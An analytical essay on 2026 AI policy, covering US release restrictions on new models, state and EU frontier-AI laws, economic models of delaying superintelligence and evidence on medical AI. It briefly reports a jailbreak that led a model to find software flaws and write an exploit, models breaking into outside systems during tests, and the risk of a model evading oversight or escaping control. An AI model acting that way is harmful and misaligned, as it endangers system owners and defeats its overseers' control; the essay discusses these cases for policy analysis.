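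On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of cyber ability. The order does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing a model, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

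Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that it acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. It could not reliably check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

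The government then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first pre-emptive request of its kind to an American AI company. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

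| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Export controls, three days after release | Request to limit the launch to approved partners |
| Legal force | Binding | Formally none |
| Concern | A reported jailbreak | Cyber ability like that of Mythos |
| Time without general access | 19 days for Fable | 13 days from the start of the preview |
| Restriction on training | None | None |

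Some people called these weeks a pause on deployment. It was a narrow one, since Anthropic's other models and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and a clinic that had moved to Fable 5 could have gone back to an older Claude. But the order against Anthropic was harsher than most of the slowdown proposals, because it removed a model that customers were already using. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

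OpenAI's delay was voluntary only in a limited sense. A White House official insisted that "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)), which is correct under the executive order. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had shut down its rival's best models, so refusing would have taken courage.

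### What counts as failing

The Anthropic episode tested the idea of a release gate just after the company had asked for one. Anthropic said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. It thought this order met none of those conditions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not check the reasons for it.

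Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the evidence. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms on ordinary coding. The government then lifted the controls.

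Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but it is probably right that a single narrow jailbreak is a poor reason to recall a model. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a release rule that required this would block all new models. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

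If regulators apply that first criterion by comparing each new model only with those already on the market, they could approve a series of models, each barely more dangerous than the last, until the newest were far more dangerous than the first. Release controls also need some fixed limits, such as a ban on releasing any model that can guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, whatever its competitors can do.

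The government has not yet published a standard of its own. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed its framework, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found in September that it was still unpublished.

### Cyber defence as a reason to leave training free

In August, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against stopping development. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause after several models broke into outside systems during tests. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) mostly blames the way people set up the tests and proposes fixing the test environments instead.

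The main argument is that a pause in development would let cyber attackers catch up with defenders. A determined group of attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, so defenders have to stay ahead.

This is a good argument against a pause that only careful companies observe, but a weaker one against a pause that binds everybody. Neither side would then get a model better than today's best, and defenders could spend the time repairing the flaws that existing models can already find. Attackers would still catch up with the frontier, but the systems they attacked would be better protected by then. Londoño doesn't consider this possibility.

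Sanders also cited the creation of new viruses with the help of AI. Londoño answers that these viruses attack bacteria, and that they quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. They might one day treat drug-resistant infections. The correction is fair, and a broad halt might delay medical work like this. But the viruses' usefulness does not show that a model able to design them would be safe for anyone to use, which is what a release gate is meant to determine.

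Londoño does not ask for release controls, and a reader could accept the point about defenders while opposing any controls. Controls are compatible with that point if defenders get new models first. The June executive order provides for this by letting the government and developers choose trusted partners for early access. It also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, frontier models. The difficulty is choosing the partners. OpenAI objected that the process kept its best tools from many cyber defenders, and a small hospital is less likely to get early access than a large bank.

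### What the law requires at each stage

None of the main laws on frontier AI bans training a large model, and most of their duties begin at or near release. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, although this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act's recitals also exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights.

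The exemption is partial. A developer that expects to sell a model above the Act's threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will qualify, which may be before training ends. Once the model is on the market, the developer must assess serious risks from its development as well as its use. But a company that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own research might have no obligations to the Commission.

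California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff is not deployment. But the law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers internal use, including the possibility that a model evades the company's oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

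The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It calls for faster incident reports and requires the regulator's agreement to any change in the three-month schedule. The Act also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement does not amount to a licence to train.

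| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in training operations | 10²⁵ (presumption of systemic risk) | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning |
| During training | Notice to the Commission | Published safety framework | Published safety framework and disclosure statement |
| Internal use | Exempt if purely internal | Regular risk summaries, sent confidentially | Regular risk summaries, sent confidentially |
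| At release | Documentation, tests and risk reduction | Public report on or before the day | Public report on or before the day |
| Critical or serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model on safety grounds | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None | None |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California makes developers publish their reports, while the EU has them send comparable information to regulators. Publication lets doctors and independent researchers read the results, though both states let developers black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger security.

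The state laws have gaps. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer might not have to report it as long as nobody was hurt, the damage didn't exceed a billion dollars, and the agent hadn't deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The three-month summaries are also slow. GPT-6 Astra's successor followed it by about ten weeks, so the state could learn about the risks of using a model internally after that model had already helped to build the next one.

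*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the California law because disclosure gives later lawmakers evidence to work from. AI changes so quickly that acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. The report adds that California must still respond to recursive self-improvement and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

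Illinois went a little further in July with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might find that a company had failed to follow its own rules, but a yearly audit will come too late to delay most releases.

### The bill that leaked in October

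In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws.

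The leaked bill was much weaker than Amodei's June proposal, under which the government or bodies it authorised would test each model and could block any that posed an "unacceptable" risk. The bill put the burden of proof on the government and required it to show that the danger was imminent. That seems hard to do for a model that nobody outside the company has used. A terrorist might need months to make a biological weapon, so the risk could be very large and still not be imminent on the day of release.

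One defence of the court requirement is that Anthropic had just lost its best products for almost three weeks over evidence it considered trivial, and a judge might have prevented that. But a law could give developers a quick appeal and still make them show that a model is safe, as a drug company must. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

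### The developer's own use

The main objection to a release gate is that it doesn't restrict the developer's own use. A model that fails the test stays on the company's servers, where researchers can use it to build a more capable one. If the gravest danger is recursive self-improvement, the gate targets the wrong stage. Blocking a release might make matters slightly worse, because chips that would have served customers become available for research, and outsiders who might have found the model's faults never see it.

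People who favour release gates argue that the gates also influence training, because frontier models are expensive to train and a company that cannot sell one cannot easily pay for the next. If investors expect a regulator to reject unsafe models, developers will have a reason to train safer ones from the start. This argument holds for most products, but less so for a model whose main value is speeding up the company's own research. A developer might be happy to keep such a model to itself for a few months and sell its successor.

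Supporters of release controls can also argue that a company knows its own staff. It can log everything employees do with a model and switch the model off in a minute, which it cannot do with millions of strangers. Reporting rules in California and New York also give those states some information about internal risks without stopping research. This is a reasonable answer to misuse by people, but it relies on the company to monitor itself, and it helps less if the model itself gets out of control.

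A third answer is to use the release tests inside the company as well. Amodei's June plan already included tests for loss of control and automated research, but a bad result would only have blocked deployment. His November plan added the waiting period and a power to block internal training, evidently because he had come to think that controlling release was not enough.

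## The case against slowing either, and the cost of waiting for new models

Some people oppose all the delays discussed so far, whether to training, to the release of a finished model or to use in hospitals. They think that existing AI has done little compared with what future models could do, and that a rule postponing those models will therefore cause deaths, even if every existing model stays in use.

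The case against slowing frontier development is strongest for diseases that nobody can treat well. Existing models can draft a note or read a scan, but nobody has yet used one to regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. If a far more capable model could find a treatment that does this, each year of delay would leave another year's patients without it. More capable AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as a new pandemic. An exemption for medical software does not answer this argument, because a pause in frontier training would still prevent developers from building the models that might help these patients.

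*Stop the AI Pause* (April 2023), by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, made an early version of this case in reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter. The American Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute both published it. The writers had learned at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that detects strokes and cancers early, and about research into new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. They warned that a pause might delay or prevent such advances. They also argued that existing law could handle real harms as they arose, and that a one-sided halt would weaken democracies against China.

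However, they misread the letter as a call to freeze deployment as well as research, so stroke detection was a poor example. Alzheimer's treatments are a better one, but the three did not estimate how much harm a six-month delay would do.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction by AI a serious subject, has since tried to calculate the harm from delaying superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing. He counts only the interests of people now alive (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations for later work.

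His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

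Almost nobody faces a choice between now and never, so Bostrom's second model lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. The risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one. The delay that gives people now alive the most expected years is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In plain terms, another year's wait is worthwhile if it removes more risk than it costs in deaths among people who would have survived the launch. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about two percentage points. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die each year, and four in five of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also costs about two points. The best delay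 is therefore short, about eight months.

These are some of the delays calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
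| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk is high and safety research reduces it slowly. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if research barely reduces it, waiting achieves little.

Some of these answers are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. A government would have to settle such questions of value before it could use the table.

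Bostrom would often slow deployment but not development. In a more detailed model, he separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between its completion and its full deployment. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they complete the system, when they can study it directly and use it to help them, and more slowly after that. He concludes that the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach AGI quickly, perhaps sooner than companies otherwise would, and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

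He also considers safety tests during that pause. Developers do better if they let the results set the launch date, sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, than if they fix it in advance. This favours the conditional limits that Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November over a pause of set length.

The plan depends on a pause that may not be possible. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause would end automatically when a rival caught up. But he admits that any present lead is only a few months. The model also assumes that catastrophe can occur only at launch, so a finished system is harmless while its developers study it. If an unreleased system could escape or seize control, hurrying to build it would be much more dangerous than the model implies.

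A less obvious problem is the death rate, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year by dividing one by 40 years, as if people of every age were equally likely to die. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people now alive. The rate will rise as they grow older, but it should stay below 1% for the next decade. At 1%, the best delay in the 20% example grows from eight months to about eight and a half years. So the model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay, and with a more realistic death rate it can support a fairly long slowdown.

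### Jones's model of wealth and extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones adds wealth to the comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so in his model society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). He estimates that the ratio for Americans is now about six.

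How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money adds less to people's well-being as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, society should not use it at all at either value of γ.

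Jones then supposes that the AI poses a one-time risk when people first switch it on, and that it may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk society should accept if growth rises to 10%.

| How fast extra money loses its value | AI makes people richer only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
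| Faster (γ = 2) | 5% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2% | 27% |

Wealth alone therefore justifies only a small gamble unless γ is close to 1. Even infinite wealth would raise the middle figure only from 5% to 7%. Longer life justifies a much larger gamble because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Opponents of a slowdown should therefore base their case on medicine. But the medical advances would have to be extraordinary, since curing one common cancer would come nowhere near halving the death rate.

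Jones, like Bostrom at first, compares using the AI with never using it. He notes that waiting might be better while safety research can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added pauses to the model. Houlden found an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### How much safety a year must buy

The inequality given earlier for the cost of a delay avoids most of these assumptions. For a one-year delay, people now alive break even at

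required cut = d × f × (1 − e)

Here *d* is the share of people who die each year (about 0.75%), *f* is the fraction of those deaths that the delayed technology would prevent, and *e* is the fraction of those preventable deaths that existing models could prevent in the meantime.

The assumption most favourable to opponents of a delay is that the new technology would prevent every death from its first day and existing models can't prevent any. A one-year delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, and it must cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.25%, to offset them. If the technology would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required cut is also a tenth as large. If hospitals also keep using existing models during the delay, and those models can prevent a fifth of the deaths the new technology would prevent (an invented figure), the required cut falls by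 another fifth.

| Assumption | Extra deaths from a one-year delay | Required cut in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| New technology would prevent all deaths | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points (1 in 133) |
| It would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million | 0.075 points (1 in 1,330) |
| The same, but existing models prevent a fifth of those | 5 million | 0.06 points (1 in 1,670) |
| The same, but each patient saved gains only 10 years | 5 million | 0.015 points (1 in 6,700) |

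The last row is in years of life instead of lives. Most people who die in a given year are old, and an ordinary cure might give them another 10 years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If superintelligence would give everyone centuries, this adjustment is unnecessary, because an old patient who dies loses as much as a young one.

The harm from waiting for new models depends most on the fraction of deaths they could prevent, which nobody knows. Using existing models during the pause makes a smaller difference unless they can do a large part of what the new ones would.

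Someone who thinks a year of safety research could lower the risk from 10% to 9% should accept the delay even in the first row. But the requirement applies to every year of a longer pause. In the first row, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by at least 7.5 percentage points, which is impossible for anyone who puts the total risk at 5%. A pause that does not lower the risk is not worth the delay in any row. Nobody can measure a change of one in 1,670 in the chance of extinction, so people who agree on all the medical assumptions can still disagree about the pause.

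The average also obscures a conflict between the interests of old and young people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in a year. For an 85-year-old the chance is about 9%, so waiting would be in that person's own interest only if it brought a very large gain in safety. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want superintelligence early, and that a government that prioritizes the worst off should therefore wait less.

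### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent every later life. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would then prevent 100 billion future lives as well as end the 8.3 billion present ones, and the required cut in the first row would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.06. With a longer future it would fall almost to zero. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely.

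Jones found an apparent exception when he assumed infinite wealth and a γ of 2. Giving the future more weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI left the death rate unchanged, but raised it from 30% to 91% if AI halved the death rate. In his model, a society that refuses the gamble never gets the longer lives, so every later generation loses them. After a temporary pause, later generations would still get them, a little late. The 91% figure is therefore an argument against a permanent ban, but it has almost no bearing on a delay of a few years.

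Olle Häggström, who criticised Anthropic's 14-day wait, was appalled by Bostrom's decision to consider people alive today first. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also objects that most people do not weigh risks the way Bostrom's model does. He writes that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, although at 58 he has more to lose from a delay than most people.

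Bostrom's models do ignore something people care about, since many parents would give up extra years of life to keep their children safe. It is harder to argue for a pause on the grounds of consent, because nobody has asked the people who would die during one either. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

### From discovery to patient

The break-even calculation leaves out the delay between the day a laboratory finishes training a model and the day the new technology saves patients. Amodei estimated seven to eight years for drug approval alone, and doctors must then adopt the drug and health systems must pay for it. *Stop the AI Pause* conceded that many of the breakthroughs it described would take years to come into use.

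Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people around the world. Yet in his models the death rate drops as soon as superintelligence is launched successfully. Superintelligence might speed up trials, but it could not determine in a month whether a drug is safe after five years.

Even if new treatments take years to be approved, a pause would still harm patients, but the harm would come later. Suppose every discovery takes eight years to reach patients. A one-year pause in 2027 would not change the number of deaths that year, since the discoveries could not have helped those patients anyway. The harm would come in about 2035, when patients would go without treatments they would otherwise have just received. By then, some 6% of the people now alive would have died with or without a pause.

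The delay is shorter if something other than AI is limiting medical progress. If hospitals and governments spent the year collecting data and building their capacity to run trials, they might shorten the eight years to seven and a half. Patients would then wait an extra six months instead of twelve, and the required cut in risk would halve. Governments could do the same without a pause and save even more people. But a slowdown causes little delay in any field where laboratories already have more promising ideas than they can test.

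### Cures without a more capable general model

Waiting would also do less harm if specialised models could find the cures, as Beren Millidge hopes. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without AGI. They could then wait 50 years to launch AGI with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than 10 years. This would make AI far safer for a modest added risk of death. In his models, though, such a breakthrough usually lengthens the best pause only somewhat, because he assumes that people discount future years and that safety research soon slows down.

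Opponents of a slowdown can reasonably reply that a far more capable general model might help most in fields where specialised models lack good data, such as Alzheimer's disease, where researchers may not even know what to measure. A general model might draw on several sciences, design better experiments and learn more from fewer patients. A government that paused frontier training would give up any discoveries that only such a model could make, however much it spent on specialised ones. That loss is plausible, but nobody knows how large it would be.

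### Grace's claim about over-regulation

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks people worry far too much about these losses. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (10 November 2026), she calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She thinks bad rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers a similarly small mistake.

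Her comparison holds for a short delay if a slowdown substantially reduces a serious risk. If a one-year delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 83 million people in expectation, about 16 times the 5 million deaths in the third row of the table. The gap is much larger if future generations count. But five million deaths are not minuscule in themselves, and a rule that slowed medicine without making AI safer would bring no reduction in risk to offset them.

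Bad rules could also raise the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to countries with fewer scruples, or a national security exemption might shift the work from companies to the armed forces, which are more secretive and more interested in weapons. People might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more. If a rule raised the risk in any of these ways, Grace's own argument about the stakes would count against it.

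Waiting has its own dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much a month of research reduces the danger of later development with the danger that existing capabilities pose during that month. The simplest version of this comparison assumes that a laboratory resumes where it stopped and proceeds at the same pace. In practice, the laboratory would have more chips when it resumed, so it might advance faster and lose some of the safety it had gained.

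The sharpest disagreement is over whether a pause would end. Grace thinks it almost certainly would, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. She compares those who fear otherwise to a person on fire who refuses water in case they never get warm again. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from 30 November 2026, wolajacy argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. Only gradual improvements in chips would then push AI forward.

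Grace is probably right that a pause would not last forever. Even in an AI winter, chips would improve until training a frontier model was cheap enough to tempt somebody. But a temporary pause can still do a lot of harm. If a one-year halt turned into a 20-year winter, the pause would have to cut the chance of extinction by at least 15 percentage points to break even in the first row of the table, or by about 1.5 points if the lost technology would have prevented a tenth of deaths. Bostrom also warns that a delay might keep getting longer, which is another reason for the fixed period that Finke recommends.

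## Whether AI already available saves lives in medicine

The break-even calculation in the previous section used an invented figure for the deaths that existing models could prevent, and clinical research does not yet provide a better one. Many studies show that medical AI can recognise disease. Far fewer have checked whether using it in hospitals reduces deaths, and almost all of those tested narrow medical AI.

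### Sepsis alarms

Newton's main example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alarm from Johns Hopkins University. The software monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and prompted a clinician to confirm each alert. The researchers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower risk of death than the others. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, puts the absolute difference at 3.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5.1. These figures imply that about 17.6% of patients died without a quick confirmation and 14.3% with one.

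The study was not randomised. Clinicians decided which patients got a quick response, and they may have responded fastest to patients with textbook symptoms, who are easier to treat, or on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but could not adjust for the rest. The software was also running for everyone in the comparison, so the study compares quick responses to an alert with slow ones and cannot show how many of these patients would have died without the software.

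A trial of a program that predicts cardiac arrest has the same weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that 1.06% of flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours had an arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of other flagged patients. Only about 46 patients had an arrest, so a few more or fewer in either group would change the result substantially.

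The evidence is better for Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, the program whose alarms nurses called inaccurate. Kaiser introduced it one hospital at a time, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with those that did not yet. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine studies of AI in live care, including this comparison. Across 19 hospitals, patients who triggered an alert were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if the program was in use, and it avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. At that rate, Kaiser's estimate of 500 lives saved a year would require about 167,000 eligible patients a year, or about 8,000 at each of its 21 hospitals, which is plausible. But remote nurses reviewed the alerts, so they may deserve some of the credit.

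Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have been less encouraging. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled studies of automated sepsis alerts, not all of which used AI. The risk of death was 31% lower with alerts in the non-randomised studies, but only 15% lower in the randomised trials. The plausible range in the trials ran from 39% lower to 17% higher, so the alerts may have had no effect. One small randomised trial in Taj and colleagues' review, however, found a benefit. At a single emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis received either standard care or care in which an AI flag also notified a pharmacist. The flag cut the wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

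Hospitals have also bought alarms that work badly. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, supplied a sepsis model to hospitals across the United States. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it identified only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives a likely reason. In a later evaluation, the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay, but 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures probably measure how often the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without, so 50% would be no better than chance. The model mostly recognised patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Epic announced an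 overhaul of the model in 2022, so newer versions may be better. TREWS differed from the start because nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design it. A hospital can't rely on evidence for one sepsis alarm when it buys another.

### From a percentage to deaths avoided

Only one of the nine studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial designed mainly to measure deaths. It took place in Taiwan and included almost 16,000 patients. A program read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and alerted the doctor if the patient seemed to be at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without alerts. For every 1,000 patients,

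deaths avoided = 1,000 × (0.043 − 0.036) = 7

The hospital has to run the program on about 143 patients to save one of them. This is also a 16% relative reduction in deaths, which is correct but sounds much larger. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 lives saved per 1,000 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the program had classed as high risk, which makes the result more believable because doctors received alerts only for those patients.

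The figure also depends on which 1,000 patients one counts. The TREWS result is 33 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients with sepsis, if the quick response caused the whole difference. But a hospital has to monitor everyone to find those patients. Even if a quick response had saved 3.3% of all 6,877 patients, that would be 227 lives among the 590,736 people monitored, or about 0.4 per 1,000.

| Program | 1,000 of whom | Deaths avoided | Randomised? |
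|---|---|---|---|
| ECG alert | Patients who had an ECG | 7 | Yes |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Eligible hospital patients | 3 | No |
| TREWS | Patients with sepsis | 33, if the quick response caused the whole difference | No |
| TREWS | All monitored patients | 0.4 at most, on the same assumption | No |

A program that saves seven lives per 1,000 patients for the price of software is well worth using, if other hospitals can repeat the result. But all three programs are narrow medical AI, so their results are very weak evidence for or against pausing frontier training.

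### Breast and bowel screening

MASAI is probably the strongest trial of medical AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a program scored each scan for risk, and a second radiologist usually read only those with the highest scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the trial's three published analyses.

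Radiologists working with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, which is the 29% increase Newton cites. They also did 44% fewer readings. In the first analysis, which covered about 80,000 of the women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and treating them only does damage. One check is to count interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings. If the program was finding dangerous tumours early, there should be fewer interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all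 the cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other group.

The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer between screenings. So most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next appointment. Radiologists might have found them at the next screening, years later, or never. Fewer cancers at the AI group's next screening would suggest that the program had found the extra ones early. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the results optimistically, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious, and points out that no analysis of the trial measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment. The reduction in work is more certain, and could matter a great deal in a country short of radiologists.

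Results from colonoscopy are similar. In a trial of 685 patients, a program that highlights suspicious tissue on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A second trial, with 1,058 patients, found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured bowel cancer or deaths, and in the first, most of the extra adenomas were small. AI can also screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist, which might save many people's sight, though not their lives. One program, tested on 900 people, correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and 90.7% of those who did not.

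### Lost skill and over-reliance

Colonoscopy has also produced the best-known evidence that doctors lose skills when they use AI. Researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. But the drop is large, and people plausibly look less carefully once they are used to AI pointing out growths for them.

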